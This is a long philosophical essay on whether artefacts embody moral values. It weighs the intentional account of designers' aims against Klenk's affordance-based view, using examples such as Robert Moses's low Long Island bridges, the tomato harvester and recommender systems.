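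His reply also has an odd consequence. When an artefact has an unexpected benefit, people can adopt it as a purpose and redesign the artefact for it, perhaps only by writing a new use plan, and the artefact then embodies the value. Hardly anyone adopts an unexpected harm as a purpose, so the harm almost never becomes an embodied disvalue, however long it continues. If the designers learn about the echo chambers and keep the system unchanged because it is profitable, they are still not aiming at echo chambers. Profit is a plausible motive. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), an article on recommender systems and European law, points out that the companies that pay for recommendations mainly want more sales or advertising revenue, and concludes that it would be unsurprising if the software favoured the preferences that make money and helped to produce them.

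Heyndels judges unintended harms differently, and thinks technologies that add to social inequality go against the value of fairness even if their makers meant well. One example is an HP camera that caused controversy in 2009 because it tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels also thinks the makers may be to blame for not knowing what their products would do.

Van de Poel cites the bread knife as a reason not to drop intentions, but proper use distinguishes the knife from the recommender without asking which values anybody intended. People who use a bread knife properly do not kill anyone with it, whereas the echo chambers form while people are using the recommender just as its designers planned. Van de Poel and Kroes themselves proposed proper use as the test for what an artefact embodies. If it were the only test, the recommender would embody a disvalue and the knife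 would not. The test would still depend on how designers planned for people to use the artefact, but manufacturers usually publish those plans as instructions.

Under this test, ordinary cars would embody pollution, because driving them properly pollutes. Van de Poel and Kroes mentioned this example in 2014 but set it aside, because they could refute the neutrality thesis by showing that some artefacts embody values, and intended features were enough to show that. Their chapter therefore allows that cars and recommenders could embody disvalues. Van de Poel ruled this out only later, when he made intention a requirement.

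### Designing for values

Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed value sensitive design since the 1980s, originally for human–computer interaction. In *Design for values* (2024), Van de Poel groups it with newer approaches such as privacy-by-design. The intentional account is meant to explain how such methods could succeed.

Designers who use these methods usually begin by asking which values matter to the people a product will affect, including people who will never use it. They then turn each value into more specific norms, and the norms into design requirements. Van de Poel's example is a health app designed for privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control, users must be able to decide who sees which data, and to change their minds later. Two teams could therefore both design for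 privacy and produce quite different apps. Applying the intentional account to either app would require knowing which idea of privacy its designers had in mind.

The designers can then test a prototype to see whether proper use realises the value they intended. They also have to keep monitoring the product after release, because its effects may change with use. For example, a product that consumes less energy is cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel out the energy saved.

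These methods need only one part of the intentional account, the claim that design can make good results more likely. Van de Poel now gives two explanations of how it can. One is that people follow the use plan, and the other, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is that the artefact makes helpful actions possible. A designer could accept either explanation without believing that intentions are part of what makes an artefact good.

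Van de Poel also admits that no good methods exist yet for checking whether a design embeds the values its designers intended. Klenk thinks the problem is more basic, because other people can rarely find out what the designers intended.

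## The argument that design intentions make values unknowable

Michael Klenk thinks that artefacts embody values, but in 2020 he published an objection to the claim that design intentions help determine which ones. If that claim is true, he argues, embodied values are epistemically opaque, meaning that people cannot reliably discover them. Separately, he argues that the intentional account leaves no room for embodied values to change.

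### The steps of the argument

Klenk's reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. On the intentional account, the value an artefact embodies depends partly on what its designers intended.
2. Anyone who wants to know that value must therefore know what the designers intended.
3. Nobody can perceive a designer's intentions directly.
4. Nobody can reliably infer them from the artefact, because many different intentions could have led to the same design choice.
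5. Designers' own records of their intentions are often missing or out of reach.
6. People therefore often cannot know which value an artefact embodies.

Few people would dispute the third step. Even if intentions were visible, people usually judge an artefact long after its designers formed them. Tollon, who accepts Klenk's objection, mentions that designers are an exception because they can observe their own intentions. But he thinks an intention should count only if other people can verify it.

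To support the fourth step, Klenk gives the example of a wooden component. The designers may have chosen wood because it was cheap, available locally or smooth to touch, to avoid a health hazard in another material, or because they thought customers would like the look of it. Someone who examines the finished object sees only that the part is wooden.

Klenk adds that designers sometimes fail to turn their intentions into working features, which makes the intentions harder to infer. This matters less than it seems to, because the intentional account also requires that an artefact be able to serve the value, and engineers can test that without knowing what anyone intended. Investigators can therefore rule out many values by examining the artefact, and need to know about intentions only for the values it can serve.

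Klenk also suggests that the results of a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe may make the problem worse. Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the programme would harm the environment, most people said the chairman harmed it intentionally. When it would help, most said he did not help it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. If people's judgements about intention depend partly on whether they think an effect is good or bad, they cannot safely use those judgements to decide whether an artefact is good or bad.

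Van de Poel pointed out to Klenk that designers often write their intentions down, in design briefs and lists of requirements. Klenk accepts that people can draw fairly reliable conclusions from such documents, because designers write them to make their aims clear. But companies keep many of them private, and others have not survived.

People also have to interpret the documents they do find. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) imagines a bottle with a faded label that reads either "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint". He advises finding out what the liquid does before drinking any. Even a legible design brief may mislead, for instance if a company mentions safety only because its lawyers told it to.

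### Identical copies

Klenk uses another case to argue that the problem is not just the practical one of missing documents, so better archives would not fully solve it. A designer makes a prototype and records what she intends it to do. Someone else reproduces it with the same functional properties but a very different intention, and records that too. The two objects are physically indistinguishable but have different histories. Klenk thinks such cases are common, because manufacturers who copy other people's products often try to keep the physical features the same.

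For example, suppose a designer invents a bottle cap that small children cannot open, and writes that she wants to prevent poisonings. Another company copies the cap exactly for its jars of bath salts, and writes that customers will enjoy the click. Both caps keep children out and both sets of records are complete, but does the copy embody safety?

Klenk presents this as a further source of uncertainty about embodied values. Everyone knows what both designers intended, so the problem is the lack of a rule about whose intentions count, not a lack of evidence. On the intentional account, somebody must have designed the artefact for the value, but "the artefact" could mean the individual cap or the design that both caps share. If it means the individual cap, the copying company's intentions seem to count, and the copy does not embody safety. If it means the shared design, the inventor's intentions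 count, and both caps embody safety.

Van de Poel and Kroes do not settle this, but they require that an artefact serve a value because of how people designed it. This arguably favours the shared design, since the copy keeps children out only because the inventor designed the original to do so.

Klenk finds it counterintuitive that two physically identical objects could differ in value, but anyone who values the mother's wedding ring above a jeweller's perfect copy already accepts that they can. The caps are a less convincing example. The daughter has an obvious reason to care which ring her mother wore, but it is hard to see why a parent should care what each company intended if both caps keep the medicine out of reach.

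The choice of rule also affects how much people can know about a cap's value. If each cap has its own value, a parent who finds one in a drawer cannot tell from the cap itself whether it embodies safety, because the other company's caps look identical. If the value belongs to the shared design, the parent does not need to know who made the cap.

### Designers who disagree

Klenk describes embodiment as a relation between a functional property, an intention and a value. He notes that when several designers want different things from the same property, the intentional account needs to specify which intention determines the artefact's value.

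Three councillors might order a bench with bars between the seats for different reasons. One wants to help frail people stand up, another wants to stop homeless people from sleeping there, and the third wants the bench to match those in the next town. If the minutes record all three reasons, a historian who reads them knows what each councillor intended but still cannot use the intentional account to work out which value the bench embodies.

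A defender could count the majority's intention, the intention of whoever was in charge, only what everyone agreed on, or every intention that helps explain why the bench has bars. On the last option, the bench might embody both care for frail people and hostility towards homeless people. The two are consistent, since people can have reasons to welcome a thing in one respect and object to it in another. But this last rule becomes unclear if either councillor's wish alone would have been enough to get the bars installed.

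Legal philosophers face a similar difficulty, because many people take part in making a law. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats laws as artefacts, accepts that one law may have several intentions behind it. It also discusses the view that an act counts as making law only if there is some collective intention. It concludes that an artefact can exist without any author's intention, as long as people's use of it gives it a function and maintains that function. Applying this conclusion to the bench would make the councillors' disagreement unimportant, but it would also mean giving up the intentional account.

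Van de Poel suggested to Klenk the less drastic solution of considering everything people did in creating an artefact, not only what they intended. Klenk replies that people might then confuse judgements about the artefact with judgements about how its makers behaved. For example, if the company that built the bench cheated its workers, that is a reason to condemn the company, but it does not obviously make the bench worse.

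The copied cap and the disputed bench therefore show that the intentional account is incomplete. Its defenders could complete it by choosing a rule for such cases, but they could not find that rule through historical research. The cases do not show that values would still be unknowable once a rule was chosen.

### What several features can show together

The wooden component raises the problem of missing evidence, but investigators can usually examine several features. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make.

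Suppose a toy cart was designed mainly for either children's safety or low cost, and an investigator initially thinks the two equally likely. The investigator then sees that the cart is wooden. Designers would choose wood with a probability of 0.9 if they aimed for safety and 0.8 if they aimed for low cost. The probability that they aimed for safety is now 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.8, or about 53 per cent, so the investigator has learned almost nothing about the designers' aim.

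The investigator then notices that somebody has rounded every edge, which takes extra work. Designers would do this with a probability of 0.7 if they aimed at safety, but only 0.1 if they aimed at low cost. The investigator multiplies the probabilities of the two features for each aim and gets 0.63 for safety and 0.08 for low cost, so the probability that the designers aimed at safety rises to about 89 per cent.

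| What the investigator knows | Probability of the feature if the aim was safety | Probability of the feature if the aim was low cost | Resulting probability that the aim was safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The cart is wooden | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| The edges are also rounded | 0.7 | 0.1 | 89% |

The calculation assumes that the features are independent of each other for any given design aim. If designers who wanted to cut costs often rounded the edges of wooden carts because wood is easy to sand, the rounded edges would be weaker evidence that the designer aimed for safety.

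Klenk leaves room for this reply. He says that combinations of design choices might allow more reliable inferences, but that nobody has yet shown this. He also accepts that people may correctly infer intentions in some unusual cases, but asks defenders of the intentional account to show that people can do so more often than not.

The calculation does not show this, partly because it includes only two aims. Suppose the designers might instead have wanted the cart to be pleasant to touch, and that this aim would make wood and rounded edges exactly as likely as safety would. If all three aims start out equally likely, the probability of safety after both discoveries is only about 47 per cent. To distinguish safety from pleasantness, the investigator has to think of pleasantness as a possible aim and then look for a different kind of feature, such as wheels that cannot trap a child's fingers.

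Miller's Values-Principle covers the extreme case, in which no other reasonable aim would explain the feature. In other cases, an investigator has to weigh several explanations, usually without reliable figures for any of them.

### Trusting the engineer

Klenk considers two other ways to defend the intentional account. The first, which he calls "Trust-the-engineer", is to show that when designers intend an artefact to serve a value, it reliably does. He doubts this because designs often fail, or succeed by luck. The second, the "predestination" reply, is to show that there are only a few ways to design an artefact to serve a given value. He doubts this because people can realise a moral value in many ways.

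These reasons are not equally strong. An investigator can discover a failed design by testing it. A design that serves a value by luck is more of a problem, because it may look just like one intended to serve that value.

People can design for the same value in many ways, but this also does little to make values unknowable. A dyke, a storm barrier and a raised mound are very different structures, but an engineer could recognise each as protection against floods. Klenk and Tollon both say that intentions "underdetermine" design choices, which suggests that one intention could lead to several designs. But their argument requires that several intentions could lead to the same design, as the wooden component illustrates.

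In the toy cart example, rounded edges are good evidence that the designer valued safety mainly because cost-cutting designers seldom round them. If cost-cutting designers rounded edges as often as safety-minded ones, the investigator would learn nothing from the edges, even if safety-minded designers always rounded them. A better defence would therefore show that artefacts that serve a value rarely come about for other reasons. This is plausible for dykes but not for wooden parts.

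### Courts and historians

Intentions are easier to discover than Klenk suggests. Courts convict people of murder even though jurors cannot see into a defendant's mind. Jurors may learn that he bought poison, insured the victim's life and lied to the police. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they can leave little doubt about what he intended.

Heyndels makes a similar point about historians, who check sources and compare explanations to study what people intended artefacts to do, as in the dispute over Robert Moses's bridges. He accepts that this work is often difficult and requires training, but argues that anyone who thinks it impossible would have to reject an established discipline.

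Klenk anticipates this kind of reply. He says his claim is only about design intentions, not intentions in general, and again points to designers who fail to carry theirs out. But this does not distinguish designers from other people, since a poisoner can also fail and courts still convict people of attempted murder.

A better reason for treating artefacts differently is that the evidence of intent is often worse. A court usually deals with one defendant and a few events, and can question witnesses. A product may be the work of hundreds of people, some of whom died long ago. Courts must also acquit when doubt remains, so they can reach a verdict without knowing what the defendant intended.

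The comparison still shows that Klenk's objection applies to some artefacts more than others. People can know a great deal about design intentions when the records are good, as they are for the Dutch dykes. But philosophers' favourite examples may make this look easier than it is, because the intentions behind most products are less obvious. Heyndels says philosophers write about gas chambers, sea dykes and benches with spikes because there is little doubt about what their makers intended.

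### Judging artefacts by what they do best

Archaeologists often have no records. Dennett argues that in such cases people work out what an artefact is for by asking what it would be good at. In 1900, divers found the Antikythera mechanism, a complicated set of bronze gears, in an ancient Greek shipwreck. It might have been a clock, or the machinery of a moving statue. Dennett thinks it was almost certainly a model of the planets, because calculations from the gears show that it would have represented their movements accurately, as far as the Greeks understood them.

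The same reasoning can count against an interpretation. The architectural historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc thought a device called a cerce was movable staging for building cathedral vaults. John Fitchen later argued that it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that builders used it only as an adjustable template.

A defender of the intentional account could use this method to infer intentions. People usually choose features that suit their purposes, so whoever made an excellent model of the planets probably meant to make one. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) points out that Dennett himself later described reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons.

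In his 1990 essay, however, Dennett gives designers' intentions much less importance. He regards an inventor as just another user, whose intentions are only of historical interest if other people find better uses for the invention. He thinks people can judge functions more reliably if they ignore the records of research and development. He also denies that there must be one right answer to what a thing is for. If he is right, losing a design document matters much less than Klenk suggests, and the intentional account is wrong to make values depend on what the document would have revealed.

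In 2008, Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen criticised Dennett's method of interpreting artefacts. Vermaas and colleagues report that the two first considered whether people actually interpret artefacts this way. They reviewed psychological experiments, some involving artefacts that people made for one purpose but used for another, or that were not quite suited to their intended purpose. Psychologists disagree about how much weight people give to the designer's original intentions. The experiments show that people take those intentions into account, but not that they identify them correctly.

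Vaesen and van Amerongen then considered whether people should interpret artefacts as Dennett recommends. Their example is a group of Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which could have worked as electric batteries. The vessels may well be batteries if we judge them by what they would be good at. A rival theory is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. An archaeologist who considered only how well the vessels work would have no reason to think of that theory.

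This example supports the intentional account by showing that archaeologists can use what they know about a culture's beliefs to interpret objects whose makers left no explanation. But it also weakens the account, because an object can seem well suited to a purpose its makers never had, and experts still disagree about what the vessels were for.

Vermaas and colleagues conclude that people interpret artefacts both with and without reference to designers. For example, an investigator may say after a gas explosion that a light switch functioned as a detonator, without supposing anybody designed it to be one.

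### From functions to values

Even if archaeologists can discover an artefact's function, they may not know which value it embodies. Vaesen (2011) complains that philosophers who describe artefacts as having a dual nature are too quick to reduce designers' intentions to function. Designers also care about how a product looks, what it costs and how safe it is.

This makes little difference for a dyke, because its function is to keep people safe. It matters more for a chemical plant, whose safety is not part of its function. Suppose a plant has unusually thick tanks and few accidents. The engineers may have chosen the tanks to protect the workers or to lower the company's insurance premiums. Arguably it does not matter which, since in both cases they designed the plant to prevent accidents. But they may instead have chosen thick tanks because the supplier had no others. In that case the plant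 is safe by luck, so it does not embody safety on the intentional account, and nobody could find this out by inspecting the tanks.

Heyndels argues that if people can identify functions, they can identify moral values too. This is more convincing for artefacts such as dykes and death-camp furnaces, whose functions are themselves good or evil, than for chemical plants. Klenk's objection is therefore strongest when an artefact's value depends on more than its function.

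### Whether a theory is false if its values are hard to know

The intentional account could still be true even if people often cannot find out which values artefacts embody. An unsigned letter has an author even if nobody can identify them, and a loose stair gives people a reason to step over it even if nobody has noticed it. To conclude that an unidentifiable value does not exist, Klenk would need something like Pitt's premise that people must be able to identify embodied values, but Klenk's argument does not rely on that premise.

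Tollon also objects that if people have to ask what the designers intended, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, and there is little point in saying that the technology embodies them. But the evidence that a thing has a property can be found outside that thing. For example, a collector may have to consult a printer's records to find out whether an old banknote is genuine, even though being genuine is a property of the banknote.

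Other morally important facts about an artefact's history are hard to discover by examining the artefact. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that developers could design an AI system to respect privacy by training it only on data people had agreed to provide. An outsider might be unable to tell from the finished system whether anyone had agreed, but would not conclude that consent is irrelevant to privacy.

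Klenk presents his objection as a strong reason to look for another account, not as proof that the intentional account fails. He considers the difficulty of knowing values a severe drawback because the account is supposed to guide engineers. The criticism is fair, but the drawback affects some people more than others. Designers who are still working on a product usually know what they want it to do, so they can use the account to decide what to aim for. It is less useful to inspectors, customers and later engineers, who have to judge what somebody else has made.

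Designers can also be unsure of their own intentions. Dennett recalls umpiring a baseball game in which he signalled that a runner was out while shouting "Safe!" When the players asked which he had meant, he did not know. He decided his words should count because he had more practice at speaking than at hand signals, but he admits anyone else could have reached the same conclusion. Similarly, an engineer who tries to remember years later whether she chose wood for its safety or its price may have to guess.

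## Two test cases: the Long Island bridges and the tomato harvester

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) contains a famous story of malicious design, about the Long Island bridges, and a less famous one of serious harm without malice, about the tomato harvester. Together they test how far historical evidence can settle what an artefact embodies. Winner wrote about power and authority more than about moral values, but later writers on embodied values borrowed his examples.

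Winner thought artefacts could be political in two ways. The design of a particular thing can favour some people over others, as he thought those of the bridges and the harvester did. Other technologies need a certain kind of social organisation to work. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, point out that he meant a practical need, not a logical one. They also complain that philosophers read the essay apart from Winner's other work and so concentrate on the direct effects of single objects.

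### Where the bridge story comes from

Winner's accusation against Robert Moses concerned about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. According to the essay, the buses were twelve feet tall and some of the bridges had nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Bus passengers, many of them poor or Black, would therefore have found it hard to reach Jones Beach, the state park Moses opened in 1929.

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces it back to Caro's interviews with two men. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed how low one of the bridges looked, decades after they were built. He measured the next one with a yardstick, found it was eleven feet high at the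 kerb, and concluded that Moses had meant to keep buses out. Joerges knows of no earlier source for the claim that Moses intended this.

Only Shapiro's testimony is direct evidence of what Moses wanted. Koppelman inferred the purpose from the bridges' height, which is the kind of inference Klenk considers unreliable. Shapiro was speaking long after the events, but he does not seem to have held a grudge, since Joerges describes him as speaking approvingly of Moses's determination.

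Caro's claim was more modest than many retellings. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes him as writing that buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous". He added that buses needed permits to enter state parks and that Black groups found these very hard to get, particularly for Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway branch line to the beach.

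Joerges compares later retellings of the story to a game of Chinese whispers. One German sociologist wrote in 1994 that the parkways were the only way to reach the beaches. Winner's own account also changed. In a new preface to *The whale and the reactor* (2020), he places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road, and attributes the story to Koppelman without mentioning Shapiro.

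### The case against the story

Joerges's main objection is that buses could not have used the parkways anyway. American parkways began in the nineteenth century as long parks with carriage drives through them. The authorities kept out commercial vehicles, which by the 1920s meant trucks and buses. Joerges mentions one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long debate.

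If a rule already excluded buses, Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out, and the state had little reason to pay for higher ones. The engineers who corresponded with Joerges gave this explanation, as does the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*. Jackson cites Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, who said they were low because of cost. So two people with inside knowledge gave different reasons, each reported by a historian.

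The ban weakens the story but doesn't refute it. A later government could repeal a rule more easily than it could raise two hundred bridges, and the Mount Vernon case shows that bus companies could win exceptions. A planner who wanted to keep buses out permanently might have used both a ban and low bridges.

Joerges also argues that the bridges did not control who reached the beaches. Trains had run to Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. Jones Beach still remained largely white, but he thinks this had other causes. In 1951 Moses told the mayor that the 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to the already overcrowded Coney Island. But Joerges did not survey visitors, and he admits that his information about who uses the beach today may be impressionistic.

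Woolgar and Cooper's *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999) ends with a bus timetable. Berry (2015), on a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes their remark that they had considered publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable is evidence against the version in which no bus could reach the beach, but not against Caro's, in which buses got there slowly by local roads. Thomas Haigh, another member of the list, suspected that Caro had been right about the early years and that buses had since become lower.

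Woolgar and Cooper did not believe the timetable settled the matter. In a reply to them, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges quotes their warning against supposing that anyone has "definitively established Moses' true intentions". They regard the story as an urban legend, which people will keep changing and retelling whatever the evidence. Joerges concedes that his own version is open to challenge too. He says he chose historians sympathetic to Moses because he wanted to argue against the idea that designers can control society through what they build. His portrait of Moses therefore calls for some caution, but the ban on buses does not depend on it.

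### Measuring the bridges

Neither side in 1999 had compared the heights of Moses's bridges with those on similar roads. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, did so in 2017. He had long doubted the story, although he thought Moses was clearly a bigot. According to History News Network, he recorded the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway and of 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State took drivers towards Jones Beach.

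The Southern State bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism reports that their clearance on the eastbound side averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and that four were below eight feet. The comparison included earlier parkways in Westchester County, north of the city, whose bridges had served as models for those on Long Island. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

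This is good evidence against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. If his engineers had simply followed custom, their bridges should have been about as high as the ones they copied. Like the rounded edges on the toy cart, the extra lowness is a feature that the innocent explanation gives little reason to expect.

The measurements do not rule out every innocent explanation, since a tighter budget could also have produced lower bridges. And if buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner wrote, the average Southern State bridge could have been almost three feet higher and still have stopped them. The Westchester bridges were low as well. If they too were under twelve feet, Moses could have blocked such buses by copying their height, so a plan to exclude buses would not by itself explain why he went lower. He may have wanted a margin in case someone built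 lower buses, but the measurements do not show that either.

Even if Moses lowered the bridges to keep buses out, he may have had more than one reason for doing so. Campanella himself notes that banning large, noisy vehicles was essential to the look of the early parkways and had nothing to do with race. Joerges emphasises how carefully Moses fitted each bridge into the landscape. Moses could have ordered the same bridges whether he wanted a quiet, pretty road or a beach reserved for white people.

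To tell these motives apart, a historian needs evidence about Moses's attitude to people as well as to traffic. The permits are more useful than the bridges, because a dislike of buses cannot explain a rule that made it harder for Black groups to charter them. The railway veto is weaker evidence, since Moses might have wanted to protect the beach from crowds of any kind. Joerges also cites Moses's old friend Frances Perkins, who recalled that he regarded the common people as dirty and complained that they threw bottles all over Jones Beach. Caro got her recollection through Shapiro.

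NYC Urbanism concludes from the heights, Shapiro's testimony and the railway veto that Moses probably did lower the bridges to exclude poor and minority visitors. This seems reasonable, but some parts of the conclusion are better supported than others. The measurements support Shapiro's claim that Moses wanted the bridges unusually low. The evidence for a racial motive depends much more on Caro, who is the source for both Shapiro's testimony and the permits, so these corroborate each other less than two independent records would.

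### What the bridges would embody

On the intentional account, the bridges do not embody racial exclusion if Moses cared only about scenery, even if they kept the same people away. If he did want to exclude Black visitors, but the fares and permits would have kept them away even without the bridges, it is less clear what the bridges contributed. They might then resemble the bad pacemaker, whose designers intended a value that the device could not serve. The longer bus journeys that Caro describes suggest that the bridges had some effect, but nobody in the dispute has measured how many people stayed at home because of them.

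Miller uses the bridges as an example without taking a side on the history. His test gives no clear answer here, because the low bridges could also reasonably be justified as a way to save money on a road closed to buses. A hypothetical Moses would be enough for Heyndels to refute the claim that technology is neutral, but it would not show what values the actual bridges embody.

The dispute also bears on Pitt's challenge to find the prejudice in an overpass blueprint. Campanella's result depends on how one set of bridges differs from another, so it could not have come from a single blueprint.

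### The tomato harvester

Winner introduces his second case by saying that many of the most important political technologies do not fit the categories of "intended" and "unintended". In these cases, he writes, "the technological deck has been stacked" in advance to favour certain interests.

Researchers at the University of California began developing a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. Before then, crews of farm workers went through each field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes each time. The machine goes along each row once. It cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in the later models Winner describes, sorts it electronically. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, plant breeders developed tougher tomatoes, which Winner says were also less tasty.

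Studies that Winner cites estimate that the harvester saved about five to seven dollars per ton compared with picking by hand. But each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the state produced many more tomatoes. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry.

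Winner attributes this to a long process in which university research, invention and the profits of large farms reinforced one another, not to a plot. A farm workers' organisation sued the university, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests at the expense of workers, small farmers and consumers. The university replied that accepting this argument would mean ending all research with any practical use.

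The figures alone do not show how much of the change the harvester caused. The Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms on temporary contracts, ended in 1964, and growers who lost those workers had a new reason to buy machines. Some small farms might also have closed without the harvester. To work out an artefact's effect, a historian has to judge what would have happened without it, just as working out an intention means judging between rival motives. But a historian studying effects can use records to count growers and jobs, without knowing what the researchers were thinking.

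### Harm without a plot

If an artefact can embody only the values its designers aimed at, the harvester may embody efficiency, but it does not embody injustice to farm workers or small growers. That harm was unintended, like the echo chambers the recommender system creates, though it is easier to count. If harmful effects in proper use were enough, the harvester could embody injustice, because growers who used it to replace workers were using it exactly as its makers had planned.

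A defender of the intentional account could answer that the injustice lies in the university's research policy, or in an economy that gave displaced workers too little help. This is plausible for the small growers, whose problem was the machine's price and the size of farm it suited. Public loans or shared ownership might have changed the result without changing the harvester.

The lost jobs are harder to separate from the design. A harvester lowers costs largely by doing work that people used to do, so designing it to save labour means designing it to need fewer workers. The researchers need not have wanted anyone to be unemployed, but it would be odd to call the reduction in work an accident, like an unforeseen defect. The intentional account includes no rule for cases where the designer's goal and the harm are so close together.

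Van de Poel suggests that designers should redesign a product once they discover that it regularly causes harm, but this too is of limited help. Engineers could change a recommender system to show people a wider range of views, but they would have no reason to build a labour-saving machine that saved no labour. They could perhaps have designed a smaller, cheaper harvester, which would have helped the small growers but not the pickers.

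### Whether the bridge dispute shows that intentions are unknowable

The two cases create different problems for a theory that makes intention necessary for a technology to embody a value. For the bridges, the theory gives a clear answer once the facts are known, but historians still disagree about the facts, and better archives could help. The harvester dispute does not depend on a secret motive, so better archives would not resolve it. The theory implies that the machine embodies no injustice, and the objection is that the theory is wrong to make intention the test.

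Klenk could cite the bridges to support his argument. Moses was a powerful public official, and his work is the subject of a very long biography and decades of research. If people still cannot agree on why he built low bridges, we seem unlikely to learn why an ordinary kettle or chair was designed the way it was.

Still, the dispute has made some progress. Campanella changed his mind because of measurements, and Shapiro's story would have looked much weaker if they had shown that the Southern State bridges were as high as the others. More evidence of this kind could make one explanation more likely, even if not certain. Examples would be early drawings with a greater clearance, a letter about the cost of raising the bridges, or the heights of the buses that ran on Long Island in the 1920s.

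The bridges show that establishing a designer's intention can take years of work, and that we may end up more certain of the designer's immediate aim than of the reason behind it. They do not show that design intentions are unknowable, but Klenk still has a practical point. The intentional account needs the reason, since keeping out buses is not itself a moral value, and hardly anyone will spend years looking for the reasons behind the design of an everyday object such as a kettle.

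## The view that values lie in what an artefact enables

In his own account of embodied values, Klenk holds that an artefact is good or bad because of what it enables people to do, whatever its designers intended. He bases this account on facts about what artefacts do, which people can discover without knowing the designers' reasons. For example, anyone can find out what a kettle does by filling it and switching it on.

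### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson invented the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An apple affords eating, and a cliff affords falling off. The word refers to the environment and the animal together, because what an animal can do depends on both. A surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid and about knee-high, but a seat that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child.

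Don Norman, who introduced the idea of affordances to designers, points out that one person can lift most chairs, but some are so heavy that only a strong person or a team can. He says that a heavy chair does not have the affordance of lifting for someone too weak to lift it. An affordance is therefore an action that a thing makes possible for certain users in certain conditions.

Writers disagree about which facts about the user affect what an object affords. In *Affordances Theory*, Pan (2026) says that people's needs, goals and abilities all shape how they can perceive and use an object. Gibson thought that an affordance stays the same when a person's needs change, so a chair affords sitting even to someone who would rather stand. Writers also disagree about whether an affordance exists if nobody perceives it. In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) sets that dispute aside and counts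 as an affordance any action that an artefact allows, whether or not the user has noticed it. Klenk thinks that an affordance can exist without anyone using it.

### Klenk's definition

According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The artefact affords an ability to a set of users in certain conditions.
2. There is reason to respond positively to that ability, in which case the value is positive, or negatively, in which case the value is negative.

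Klenk's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle, which enables its users to kill easily, in the sense that someone who chooses to kill with it has a significant chance of succeeding. People have moral reasons to oppose enabling this, so he concludes that the rifle is morally bad. It would still be bad even if its designer had only wanted to defend his country.

The same rifle enables a villager to defend her family, which people may have reason to welcome. The rifle then embodies both a positive and a negative value on Klenk's definition. He would need to compare the two to conclude that the rifle is bad overall, and his definition does not explain how to compare them.

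The definition also does not determine which value an artefact embodies. A dyke enables people to live on low land without drowning, and "safety" is the obvious name for that value. But investigators who agree that a lock on a diary enables its owner to keep secrets could still disagree about whether to call its value privacy, independence or concealment.

Another difficulty is that Klenk's definition mentions only the abilities an artefact gives people, whereas critics object to the divided bench and the low bridges because of what they prevent. He could say that the bars enable the council to keep people from lying down, but it would be simpler to follow Marchiori, who counts the actions an artefact constrains as well as those it enables.

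### The five-step argument

Klenk defends his account with the following argument:

1. Every artefact has affordances.
2. An affordance is a response-dependent property.
3. It follows that every artefact has properties of this kind.
4. Such properties are values.
5. Values therefore belong to artefacts.

The first step is easy to accept, since a chair plainly affords sitting. But natural objects have affordances too. A dune may protect a village as well as a dyke does, and a poisonous mushroom enables murder. If affordances are enough to make an artefact good or bad, they would seem to do the same for the dune and the mushroom. Klenk could accept this, since designers need to know only that their products can have values, even if natural objects can have them too.

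The second step uses the idea of a response-dependent property, which depends on both the thing and its context, including how users could respond to it. The response need only be possible. If a chair afforded sitting only while somebody sat in it, its value would depend on its use, as defenders of neutrality claim. Klenk compares affordances to colours. A red coat is red even in a dark wardrobe, because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light. Similarly, a rifle that a 3D printer produced on an uninhabited planet would still afford shooting, because someone could shoot with it if they tried in the right circumstances.

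Another of Klenk's examples is less clear. Europeans stranded in Greenland could not hunt with the local tools because they did not know the techniques. He says the tools afforded hunting but the Europeans could not take up the affordance. If we treat the tools as Norman treats the heavy chair, they afforded hunting to the local people but not to the Europeans. To count how many people an artefact enables to do something, we have to choose between these descriptions.

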